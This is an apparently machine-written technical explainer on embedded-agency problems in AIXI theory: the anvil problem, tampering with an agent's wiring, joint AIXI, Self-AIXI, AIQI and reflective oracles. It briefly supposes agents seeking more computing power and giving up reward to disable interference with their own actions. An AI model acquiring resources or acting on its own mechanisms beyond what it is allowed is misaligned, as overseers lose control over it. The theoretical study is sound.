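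How much AIXI can learn from tampering about other kinds of damage depends on how varied the tampering is. If the lever robot has only seen the effect of the light, "choices are reversed while the light is on" is a much shorter explanation than a physical account of the chip, and it doesn't predict what an anvil would do. Now suppose the engineers tamper with the chip in 20 different ways, such as cooling it, cutting individual wires and lowering the voltage. A list of 20 special rules at 15 bits each takes 300 bits. If a physical account of the chip takes 200 bits, its prior weight is $2^{100}$ times that of the list. These numbers are invented, and the real program lengths are unknown. Still, this is an improvement on the earlier dispute over which program needs extra bits to predict an ending, because engineers can make the list longer by adding tests.

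### What the argument assumes

The interference $f$ has to be computable. That assumption seems fair for electrodes, voltages and anvils, but less clearly so for damage to memory, because $f$ changes the machine's output, not its stored percepts. If an electrode altered a stored percept, the machine would calculate AIXI's answer to a history that never happened. To describe the result as interference, $f$ might have to calculate that answer too, and then it would not be computable.

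The recalculating version also needs to see what it does, though the theorem doesn't require this, because it discards its record of actions and relies on the camera instead. For example, a robot might type a digit into a door's keypad without being able to see the keypad. It chooses 4, a fault types 7, and the door opens. The accepting version has 7 in its record, so it knows the right digit, but the recalculating version believes that 4 opened the door. Wyeth proves a corollary that the agent loses nothing by ignoring its record if its percepts show every action unambiguously. He suspects that people are in much the same position, since they see their hands move and hear themselves speak, and may reconstruct afterwards what feels like a memory of having decided. He admits that this argument is far from rigorous.

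The early tampering has to be safe, since AIXI learns nothing from an experiment that destroys it. The engineers also have to do this tampering before the robot can reach an anvil, so the proposal needs the same guided training as Hutter's reply about souls and pain.

The last assumption, that the machine really calculates AIXI's ideal choice, is the hardest to satisfy. No machine in a computable world can do that for every history, and Wyeth says that his argument is on firm ground only if someone has built a very good approximation. An approximation can disagree with itself. Suppose that at step 100 the machine had a second to think and chose left, and at step 101 it goes over the same decision with better estimates and gets right. The camera shows that the left lever moved. To the machine this looks like interference, although nobody touched it. When two actions are almost equally good,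 the recalculated choice might change many times, and each change also alters the weights of the hypotheses. (Wyeth raises the possibility that such a machine would seek more computing power to reduce these apparent faults, but he has no proof.)

### What the theorem leaves open

Wyeth interprets the theorem as showing that the recalculating version deals optimally with computable interference, where "optimally" is relative to AIXI's own prior. The theorem by itself is weaker than this, since Wyeth notes that a version of it holds for every deterministic policy. For example, it holds for the recalculating version of a policy that drops an anvil on its own head at step 10 whatever it has seen. A damaged copy of that version in $\mu$ sees the same things as an undamaged copy in $\mu_f$, which is all the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't establish that either copy behaves sensibly, so everything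 good about the proposal has to come from AIXI's good behaviour in $\mu_f$.

AIXI may behave badly in $\mu_f$, as in any environment, until it has learned enough. The theorem does not rule out the robot dropping an anvil on itself on the first day, before anyone has tampered with its wiring. It also does not specify how much tampering AIXI would need to experience to learn enough. Wyeth assumes that AIXI gives a reasonable weight to any theory that people can easily describe, and that it will eventually adopt the theories that predict well. The dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter also work in $\mu_f$, so a badly chosen universal machine can still lead AIXI to drop the anvil on itself.

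The proposal weakens the behaviour claim but doesn't refute it for every prior and every history. In *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*, Wyeth later wrote that his extension "seems to solve the anvil problem in practice". Fox writes more cautiously in the wiki entry that a redefinition of this kind "may patch" the problem. Fox's wording fits the evidence better, because the step from wires to anvils relies on an argument about likely program lengths that nobody has tested on a working approximation.

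Even after years of tampering, AIXI still has no hypothesis in which its choices are computed by a chip. It can only believe that its choices come from outside the world and that the world sometimes intercepts them. Wyeth accepts this, and he suspects that the agent can learn about its physical side only through interference that affects its own results. Seeing other computers in the world might never lead it to think that it is one. He isn't certain of this, and he couldn't think of a case in which the limitation would harm the agent.

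## What happens if AIXI predicts its own actions with an ordinary universal prior?

The most direct way to give AIXI a hypothesis in which a chip produces its actions is to predict the actions instead of treating them as inputs. We can write the whole history, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as one sequence and predict all of it with Solomonoff's prior. A program that prints this sequence must generate both the actions and the percepts, so it could simulate a room containing a robot, its chip and an anvil.

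Most researchers assumed that having AIXI predict its own actions with an ordinary universal prior wouldn't work. Wyeth and Hutter looked for a solid proof of this, couldn't find one, and tried to prove it themselves. Some of their results support the idea and others count against it.

### One sequence for actions and percepts

Let $\xi_U$ be the universal prior over whole histories. It is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures $\nu_i$, with weights $w_i$, and each $\nu_i$ now gives probabilities to actions too. Write $h$ for the history before step $t$. To plan, the agent needs the probability of a percept after an action, which it gets by conditioning:

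$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}.$$

Wyeth and Hutter give the name joint AIXI to the agent that plans with these probabilities in place of AIXI's own. It keeps AIXI's choice rule. What changes is how the hypotheses gain and lose weight, as we can see by expanding the fraction:

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h\,a_t)\;\nu_i(e_t\mid h\,a_t),\qquad w_i(h\,a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}.$$

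The term $\nu_i(h\,a_t)$ is the product of the probabilities that $\nu_i$ gave to every percept and action so far. In AIXI's formula, only the percepts contribute, but in joint AIXI a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well. These actions include $a_t$, which the agent is still only considering.

Take the robot at the workbench, which earns 6 a day there and could earn 10 from the button. Suppose it gives a probability of ½ each to the button working and to the anvil being fatal. AIXI values the anvil at 5 and stays at the bench. Now let each hypothesis also predict what the robot does. If the button works, the robot drops the anvil with probability 0.8, and if the anvil is fatal, with probability 0.2. Given that the robot drops the anvil, the probability that the button works is

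$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8,$$

so joint AIXI values the anvil at 8 and drops it. If we swap the 0.8 and the 0.2, the value falls to 2. The robot has learned nothing about anvils in either case. It treats its own choice as news about the world, which makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential decision theorist.

An action can be evidence about the world only if some hypothesis links the two. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a mixture in which one program generates the actions and a separate program generates the percepts, with weight $2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}$ for policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$. The agent's actions then change the weights of the policies but not those of the environments, and conditioning on the actions gives back AIXI's prior, up to a constant factor. Joint AIXI therefore differs from AIXI only because it includes programs that generate both actions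 and percepts. The simulated room is one such program, and it has to describe the laws of physics only once to cover both the chip and the anvil.

### Planning to have survived

Joint AIXI keeps the row of maxima, which has an odd effect in combination with the new weights. Suppose that a cloud of dust hides the result of the anvil's fall for a day, so the robot's next percept is the same whether or not the anvil crushed it. Suppose also that dropping the anvil is not itself evidence either way, so both possibilities still have a probability of ½. The planner now considers pressing the button on the following day. An intact robot would press it with probability 0.5, say, and a crushed one with probability 0.01. Given a press, the probability that the robot is intact is

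$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.01}\approx0.98.$$

The planner can choose to press the button, so it expects about 9.8 a day in the long run, whereas AIXI would expect 5. In effect, the robot treats its plan to press the button afterwards as evidence that it will survive.

These numbers are invented, and the effect disappears if the robot's percepts reveal the damage before its next action. But the example shows that putting the agent's actions into the hypotheses is not enough to solve the anvil problem. The planner treats a later press as evidence of survival and also as something it can simply choose. (Wyeth and Hutter point out a related weakness, that joint AIXI predicts the next percept without conditioning on what it intends to do later.)

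### A world that copies the agent's actions

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in about the simplest world that responds to an agent. The agent chooses action 0 or 1, and each percept is a reward equal to the action it just took. AIXI's own prior gives this world a fixed weight, and an agent using that prior learns the world whatever actions it takes, but an agent using the joint prior can fail to learn it.

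The failure follows from the theorem about copied bits by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They had classification in mind, where a sequence alternates between, say, pictures of handwritten letters and the correct labels. The pictures may follow no computable rule even though each label follows simply from its picture. For joint AIXI, the actions correspond to the pictures and the percepts to the labels.

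Lattimore and colleagues build a sequence that defeats Solomonoff's prior $M$ out of shorter strings. To make one of these strings, $z$:

1. Choose a number $n$ and start with $z$ empty.
2. Approximate $M$ from below until one of the two possible next bits has a weight above $2^{-n}$, then add the other bit to $z$.
3. Repeat step 2 for as long as it finds such a bit.

Each added bit leaves behind a branch weighing more than $2^{-n}$. These branches don't overlap and their weights total at most 1, so the procedure adds fewer than $2^n$ bits. It then searches forever without printing anything more, because each of the two continuations of $z$ weighs at most $2^{-n}$. But $z$ weighs much more, because the procedure is a short program that prints it. Up to a constant factor, the share of $z$'s weight from programs that print another bit is at most $2^{1-n+K(n)}$. If $n$ is 20 and takes 9 bits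 to describe, that is about one part in a thousand. Nearly all of $z$'s weight therefore comes from programs that, like the procedure, print $z$ and then nothing more.

The construction then joins such strings together, with $n$ growing fast enough to outweigh the complexity of everything before. The agent takes the resulting sequence as its actions, and the world copies each one. For every program that prints $z$ and then stops printing, a slightly longer program prints each bit of $z$ twice but stops before the second copy of the last bit. Under this second program, the agent takes its last action and no percept ever follows. The joint prior repeatedly gives such an ending a high probability, however long the agent has watched the world copy its actions.

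The joint class includes a hypothesis that predicts every percept correctly. If each percept copies the last action, for example, this hypothesis can treat the actions as coin flips and copy each one into the next percept. But it gives each action a probability of only ½, so 100 actions reduce its weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Programs that predict the actions can then end up with more weight, even if they are wrong about the next percept. AIXI's prior avoids this problem because its hypotheses lose no weight for failing to predict the actions.

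Wyeth and Hutter draw two conclusions. To state them, let

$$\xi^U(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\xi_U(e_k\mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}\,a_k)$$

be the probability that joint AIXI gives to a whole run of percepts. In the copying world, with the defeating sequence of actions, infinitely many factors fall short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, so the product tends to 0. AIXI's own probability for the same percepts never drops below the fixed weight of the copying world. So there is no constant $c>0$ for which $\xi^U$ is at least $c$ times AIXI's prior on every history. Mathematicians express this by saying that $\xi^U$ doesn't dominate AIXI's prior. AIXI's convergence theorem relies on dominance, so joint AIXI can't simply inherit it. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's prior doesn't dominate $\xi^U$ either, because evidence from actions should sometimes help with prediction.

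The failure is milder for an agent that only predicts. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct copy never drops below some positive constant, and it follows from their proofs that the probability of the wrong bit tends to zero. A predictor that only has to guess the more likely bit will therefore eventually always be right. An agent that maximises reward does worse because it treats the missing probability as the probability that all reward ends.

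### What normalising repairs

Solomonoff himself preferred the rescaled, or normalised, prior:

$$\hat\xi_U(s\mid x)=\frac{\xi_U(s\mid x)}{\sum_{s'}\xi_U(s'\mid x)}.$$

Lattimore and colleagues prove that this version learns any computable rule that fixes some of the bits from the ones before them, even if the other bits follow no computable rule. Their proof considers the programs that break the rule at some point. We can cut off such a program's output at its first mistake, so the program describes both a finite string and where that string ends. As a sequence gets longer, the programs that describe the bits so far in this way have a vanishing share of the weight of all the programs that print those bits. The weight of the wrong next bit therefore tends to zero relative to the weight of the right one.

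Wyeth and Hutter apply this to environments. If the world is deterministic and the percepts never stop, the probability that the normalised joint prior assigns to the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. This result applies to the copying world, but it is still unknown whether it extends to worlds with chance. No one has a bound on the number of mistakes either. Lattimore and colleagues ask whether the total error is at most proportional to the complexity of the rule, as in Solomonoff's original setting, but they have no proof.

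Normalising also removes the missing probability that stood for death, so even a robot beneath an anvil is always certain that another percept will come. It can still represent death as an endless run of blank percepts with zero reward, but only if some program with enough weight predicts such a run.

Another repair is to let each hypothesis link actions to percepts but update its weight only on the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that the resulting mixture dominates both $\xi^U$ and AIXI's prior, so it does learn the copying world. However, a hypothesis that is completely wrong about the robot then loses no weight as long as it predicts the percepts, which defeats much of the purpose of including the actions.

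### Would joint AIXI choose the actions that defeat it?

In all of these theorems, an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter allow this because joint AIXI doesn't sample its actions from its own beliefs. Its behaviour may be harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to prove anything useful about its actions. But a real agent would choose its own actions and might never produce a sequence that defeats it.

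There is some reason to think joint AIXI wouldn't defeat itself in the copying world. If its actions follow any computable pattern, the percepts do too, and Solomonoff's ordinary theorem guarantees that the prior learns the whole sequence. A defeating sequence must therefore be incomputable, so it must contain infinitely many zeros. Each 0 earns the agent nothing, where a 1 would have earned it a unit of reward. To defeat itself, joint AIXI would have to keep giving up reward forever, perhaps because it kept expecting its percepts to end after a 1. Nobody has shown whether it would do this.

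The theorems therefore show that the usual proof of success doesn't apply to joint AIXI, but they don't prove that joint AIXI fails as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter think these technical difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs, at least for a theory of Cartesian agents.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes a different design, called Self-AIXI, in which the agent predicts its own actions but keeps those predictions separate from its beliefs about the world. The main aim was to save computation. AIXI searches through every possible future before each action and starts from scratch each time. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero reuse more of this work, because they train a network to predict the good moves that their search finds. Self-AIXI is an idealised agent that replaces the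 search with self-prediction.

It has AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over a class $\mathcal P$ of policies:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\omega(\pi\mid h)\;\pi(a_t\mid h).$$

The weight $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ rises when $\pi$ predicts the agent's action better than the mixture does. Let $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ be the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action

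$$\pi_S(h):=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

This rule maximizes only over the current action, whereas AIXI's also maximizes over every future action it plans. The best action now is at least as good as what $\zeta$ predicted on average, so the agent improves slightly on its predicted behaviour. The improved action enters the history, $\zeta$ learns to predict it, and the next choice builds on that better prediction. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's. They also compared rough, computable versions of the two agents in five small environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

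Without the row of maxima, an agent can expect to act badly in the future. The lever robot's wiring reverses its choices nine times in ten while a light is on. Suppose its record shows the lever that actually moved. Self-AIXI still treats its current action as free, so with the light on it keeps choosing left, like the accepting version of AIXI. But $\zeta$ learns from the record that the right lever usually moves when the light is on. Self-AIXI therefore expects a reward of about 0.1 per step with the light on and nearly 1 with it off, and it would give up some reward to switch the light off. The accepting version expects nearly 1 either way, so it wouldn't give up any. Self-AIXI's behavior here follows from its definition. Its convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the recorded actions are the ones Self-AIXI chose.

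Self-AIXI can also consider a policy that does nothing after an anvil lands, but it has trouble learning that this policy is its own. Meulemans and colleagues point out that it has a model of itself but doesn't consider itself part of the environment. Its prior treats policy and environment as independent, as in the mixture with separate programs. If the robot saw anvils crush twenty other machines, this would change $\xi$'s predictions about what anvils do to machines, but it would not automatically change $\zeta$'s predictions about the robot. A policy in $\mathcal P$ could include its own account of the physics, but if that account takes 200 bits, the policy has to repeat bits that are already in the environment program, whereas a single program in the joint prior includes them only once.

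### What the convergence proof assumes

The proof needs a grain of truth, meaning that $\pi_S$ must belong to the policy class $\mathcal P$. If $\mathcal P$ contains only the computable policies, there is no reason to expect this, because $\pi_S$ depends on universal mixtures that no program can compute. Adding $\pi_S$ to $\mathcal P$ does not guarantee a grain of truth, because it changes $\zeta$, and the best action against the new $\zeta$ may no longer be the one $\pi_S$ takes. Catt and colleagues mention that a mixture over environments is easy to put into its own class, by adding it with some weight and rescaling the other weights. They leave the choice of policy class to future work, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) supplies a suitable one using reflective oracles.

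The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". This means roughly that its shortfall from the best possible value is not much larger after the worst action it could take than after the actions it does take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases, but they don't prove it.

A small example shows why they need it. The robot earns 6 a day at its bench. A laboratory a day's walk away has a safe button that pays 10 for each day the robot presses it. The robot knows all this. Its mixture $\zeta$ contains two policies with equal weight, and both stay at the bench forever. They differ only in the laboratory, where the first would press the button every day and the second never would. The robot therefore expects to earn 5 a day there, so it stays at the bench.

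If someone carried the robot to the laboratory, it would press the button, because a single press would rule out the second policy and make all later presses certain. So the first policy is exactly Self-AIXI's own, and its weight of one half is a large grain of truth. But the robot never goes to the laboratory, so it never finds out what it would do there. It earns 6 a day forever, while a patient AIXI would walk over and earn 10. A class of two policies is artificial, but the example shows that a grain of truth alone doesn't guarantee convergence.

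### Exploration and its price

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions in the original proof unjustified, a criticism they credit to Wyeth. They change Self-AIXI so that at each step it takes a random action with small probability $\tau$, and otherwise takes the action it rates best. The robot would then eventually enter the laboratory and press the button, and so learn that it does press it.

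Random actions give every short sequence of actions some chance of happening, so the agent's predictions about itself must become accurate along all of them. Discounting makes the rewards beyond those sequences too small to matter. Kim and Lee use this to prove, without assuming that the agent is sensible off-policy, that Self-AIXI's shortfall from the best possible value eventually stays below some $\varepsilon$ that depends on $\tau$. They still need to assume a grain of truth, and they too use reflective oracles to satisfy that assumption.

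The paper's main subject is another agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment. It uses the rewards that followed its past actions to directly predict the total reward that will follow each action it could take now. This would let the lever robot learn that turning on the light leads to poor rewards, whether the cause lies in the levers or in its own wiring. But AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because the rewards it has to predict depend on its own future choices, and those depend on its predictions. An ordinary universal prior over computable predictors doesn't guarantee a grain of truth for either AIQI or Self-AIXI.

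Random exploration is also dangerous near an anvil. Suppose the robot has two actions at each step, one of which drops the anvil, and explores with $\tau=0.001$. Even if it correctly believes that the anvil would destroy it, it has a 0.0005 chance of dropping the anvil at random at each step, and a more than 99% chance of doing so within 10,000 steps. The theorem still holds for this robot because it doesn't count opportunities that the agent has already destroyed, and neither does the guarantee for Leike and Hutter's exploring agent. Catt and colleagues had chosen not to aim for guarantees of this stronger kind, partly because agents that satisfy them are certain to die.

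## Can reflective oracles put the agent inside its own hypothesis class?

Self-AIXI and AIQI both need a hypothesis class that contains the agent's own policy. The diagonal argument shows that no deterministic oracle can provide one. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an oracle that avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) announced two papers, one about the oracle and one about a version of AIXI that uses it.

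*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of matching pennies. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power and each has the other's source code. If each tried to predict the other's move by running its code, that code would run the first player's code in turn, and neither program would finish. Game theory avoids this by letting each player show heads with probability 1/2, but it treats players as special objects that must be listed in the description of the game. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players that are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds, and can still predict each other.

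### What the oracle may answer

Take a machine $T$ that can flip coins, consult the oracle and output 0 or 1. Let $P_T(1\mid x)$ be the probability that it outputs 1 after the history $x$. A query is a triple $(T,x,p)$, where $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether $P_T(1\mid x)$ is greater than $p$. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and $O(T,x,p)$ is the probability that it answers 1. If a machine repeats a query, the answers are independent. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call the oracle reflective if every query satisfies

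$$P_T(1\mid x)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=1,\qquad P_T(0\mid x)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=0.$$

The machine $T$ runs with the same oracle $O$, so $O$ has to be right about machines whose output depends on $O$'s answers. Where the definition does not require a particular answer, $O$ may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1.

If $T$ always outputs something, the only other case is $P_T(1\mid x)=p$ exactly. If $T$ may run forever, the definition can leave the oracle's answer open for a range of thresholds. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and never finishes with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 0.5 and 0 for every threshold above 0.8. A stricter definition, used from here on, also requires a single cutoff $q$ between 0.5 and 0.8, so that the oracle answers 1 below $q$ and 0 above it.

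The cutoff $q$ fills in the missing probability by replacing $T$, a machine that may output nothing, with one that outputs 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. We can find $q$ by binary search without running $T$ or knowing whether it halts. The search starts with a threshold of 1/2 and moves to 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the oracle's answer.

### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

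Now let $T$ query the oracle about $T$ itself, with an empty history and a threshold of 1/2, and output the opposite of the answer. $T$ can do this because a standard technique lets a program refer to its own source code. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $r$, $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$.

If $1-r > 1/2$, the oracle must always answer 1, so $r=1$ and $T$ never outputs 1, a contradiction. If $1-r < 1/2$, the oracle must always answer 0, so $r=0$ and $T$ always outputs 1, also a contradiction. The only remaining value is $r=1/2$, which is consistent because the query then falls exactly on the boundary, where the oracle may answer at random.

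A deterministic oracle can only have $r=0$ or $r=1$, and both fail. The coin isn't always fair. With a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning shows that the program must output 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.3.

The oracle also gives other machines an accurate forecast of the original program. A query with threshold 0.49 always returns 1, and one with threshold 0.51 always returns 0. A machine can therefore determine that the program behaves like a fair coin, but it can't predict the next output.

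### Why a reflective oracle exists

An oracle has to be consistent on infinitely many queries at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with a fixed-point theorem. They start with a guess for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1, and a guess for every machine, the probability that it outputs 1. A machine here includes the contents of its tapes, so after one step of computation it counts as a different machine. They then revise each guess using the others:

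1. If the guess for a machine is above a query's threshold, the query's new guess is 1. If it is below, the new guess is 0. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
2. A machine that halts with output 1 or 0 gets the guess 1 or 0.
3. A machine whose next step is deterministic gets the guess for the machine it turns into.
4. A machine that flips a coin or consults the oracle gets the average of the guesses for the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

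A set of guesses describes a reflective oracle if it is a permitted revision of itself. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a set exists as long as the permitted revisions have no gaps.

The freedom in rule 1 closes the gaps. For the self-defeating program, the revised value of $r$ is 1 if $r$ is below 1/2 and 0 if $r$ is above it. The graph of revised values against old ones jumps from 1 to 0 at $r=1/2$ and misses the diagonal, where the two values are equal. Allowing every value from 0 to 1 at $r=1/2$ adds a vertical line that joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

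An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose between them. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be the expected values of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

and queries it with a threshold of 1/2. If $u(0)=1$ and $u(1)=0.75$, this probability is 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. When several such agents share a world, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that they play a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone.

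Each agent works out what would happen if its own output changed and everyone else's stayed the same, which is causal decision theory. Two copies of such an agent therefore both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and each gets a payoff of 1. Yudkowsky complained that AIXI couldn't recognise its own copy. An agent with a reflective oracle can model its copy exactly, but it still doesn't cooperate with it in this game.

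### Reflective AIXI

In *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) replace AIXI's programs with machines that can consult a reflective oracle. They wanted an agent that could reason about worlds containing other, equally powerful agents. Leike and colleagues later proved that the best policy in such a world is itself computable with the oracle, which the 2015 paper had stated without proof.

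The construction starts with a list of all machines that read the history and the current action and output the next percept bit by bit. The oracle completes every machine, including those that would otherwise run forever, so each one describes an environment whose probabilities add up to 1 and none has to be removed. Reflective AIXI's hypothesis class is the set of all these environments, and its prior is a weighted mixture over them.

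This mixture is itself in the class. To show this, we need a machine with the oracle that outputs percepts with the mixture's probabilities. If the weights are computable and add up to 1, the machine can work like this:

1. Pick an environment at random according to the prior weights.
2. Keep it with a probability equal to the one it gave to the percepts so far. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
3. Output the next percept according to the environment it kept.

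In the lamp example, environment A had weight 0.8 and B had 0.2, and the lamp lit with probability 1/4 in A and 1 in B. After the lamp has lit once, a single attempt picks and keeps A with probability $0.8\times\tfrac14=0.2$, and B with probability $0.2\times1=0.2$. The machine therefore ends up with each environment half the time, which matches the weights of 0.5 from Bayes' rule. The machine can find every probability it needs by binary search, so it is already on the list.

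The usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ need more care, because a program can approximate them only from below and they may add up to less than 1. Leike and colleagues use a machine that refers to its own code. To update on the history, it divides by the probability that its completed version gave to that history. This isn't circular, since it only queries the oracle about shorter histories. If some probability is missing from the next percept, the oracle fills it in. The completed mixture $\bar\xi$ then satisfies

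$$\bar\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\ \ge\ w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

for every environment $\nu$ in the class, and this is what the convergence theorem requires.

Reflective AIXI chooses an action by comparing the values of its options, using the same kind of oracle query as before. If two actions are exactly tied, the oracle may answer at random, and either answer is correct. Ties like this made the best action so hard to compute for ordinary AIXI.

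The whole agent is therefore a machine with access to the oracle, and environments in its hypothesis class can contain it. For example, a reflective AIXI can play a board game against another reflective AIXI, and its prior gives some weight to the hypothesis that its opponent is one. The representation claim, though true of AIXI, is therefore false of reflective AIXI.

Even the world that always prints the bit its predictor rates less probable is now in the class. Suppose its weight is $2^{-20}$. Whenever the predictor gives one bit a probability even slightly above 1/2, the world prints the other, and the predictor loses at least one bit of evidence relative to the true hypothesis. The inequality above limits its expected loss to 20 bits, so this happens at most 20 times on average. After the last such loss, the predictor always gives each bit a probability of exactly 1/2, the oracle answers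 at random, and the world behaves like a coin.

### Can anyone compute it?

Leike and colleagues give a second proof that, unlike the fixed-point proof, provides a way to find the oracle in the limit. They number all the queries and search in stages. At stage $k$, the search looks for a table that answers the first $k$ queries, with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It checks a table by running the machines in those queries for $k$ steps and looking for a contradiction with the definition. If a table passes, the search tries to extend it, and if no extension passes, it backtracks. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the search can return to it only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles.

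The oracle is therefore limit-computable, and so is reflective AIXI. Leike and Hutter had shown limit-computability only for near-optimal versions of AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter say the result gives reflective AIXI a "stochastic anytime algorithm". The algorithm wouldn't be practical, because at stage 10 there are already $1025^{10}$ possible tables, more than $10^{30}$.

The exact agent still can't exist in a computable world, because the diagonal argument rules out any ordinary program that computes its mixture. A robot in such a world could run only an approximation. Being computable, the robot's world would be in the exact agent's hypothesis class, but the robot's approximate beliefs about it might be badly wrong.

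The approximation also can't reliably answer questions about itself. The stage-$k$ search checks machines for only $k$ steps, but the search itself takes more than $k$ steps, so the table at that stage can contain any answer about a machine that performs the same search. AIXItl had the same problem with its own running time. The exact oracle avoids it only because the search never ends.

### What it proves about games

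Economists already had a version of this problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game and maximise their expected payoffs eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use. This grain-of-truth condition is hard to satisfy with a rich class of strategies, because the best response to a mixture over the class tends to fall outside it.

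Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They start with the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whichever of these strategies a player expects to face, and with whatever probabilities, its best response is also in the class. But if we add a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class. A reflective oracle makes it possible to use the class of all policies computable with the oracle, which contains every computable policy and the best responses to priors over the class.

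However, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play. Leike and colleagues describe two reflective agents playing matching pennies without knowing the rules. One always shows heads, and the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The player who wants a match wins two rounds in three, and its opponent could do better by changing its pattern. But both agents keep to their patterns because their dogmatic priors predict hell if they deviate.

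A different agent, which uses Thompson sampling, does converge. It picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that a given player's policy is nearly a best response tends to 1, even if the players start out unaware that others exist.

Thompson sampling is dangerous near an anvil. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.05 to the hypothesis that the button will work after the anvil falls. A reward maximiser expects a reward of 0.5 a day from dropping the anvil and 6 a day from staying at the bench, so it stays. A Thompson sampler acts on the button hypothesis about once in 20 draws. If staying at the bench gives it no new evidence, it has a 92% chance of dropping the anvil within 50 draws.

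In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one by constructing a policy that belongs to the class and gives weight to every policy in it. Reward maximisers with these beliefs, who know the game and see each other's moves, eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about later rounds, they come to show heads about half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle, not from a deliberate choice by the agents. The oracle's influence on their beliefs can make the two actions exactly equal in value, and its random answers then break the tie.

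Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet a certain list of reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues avoid his result because their class breaks this condition. It contains a policy that, at step $t$, uses the oracle to determine what the $t$-th machine on the list would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so it eventually takes an action to which this policy gives probability zero.

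The same paper proves that the class contains Self-AIXI's own policy, but not that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy.

### Learning part of a pattern

Kusum proves that a reflective predictor always learns the copying rule that Solomonoff's universal prior can fail to learn. The proof combines the rule and the predictor into a new hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and uses the predictor's probabilities everywhere else. A machine with the oracle can compute those probabilities, so the new hypothesis is in the class. This construction fails for Solomonoff's prior because its predictions are harder to compute than its hypotheses.

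The new hypothesis and the predictor differ only on the copied bits, to which the new hypothesis gives probability 1. The predictor's probabilities for the copied bits therefore satisfy

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\xi^O(\text{copied bit } i\mid\text{history})\ \ge\ 2^{-(K+C)},$$

where $K$ is the length of the rule's description and $C$ is a constant. If $K+C$ is 20, the predictor can give a copied bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence runs. Nobody has proved such a bound for the normalised ordinary prior.

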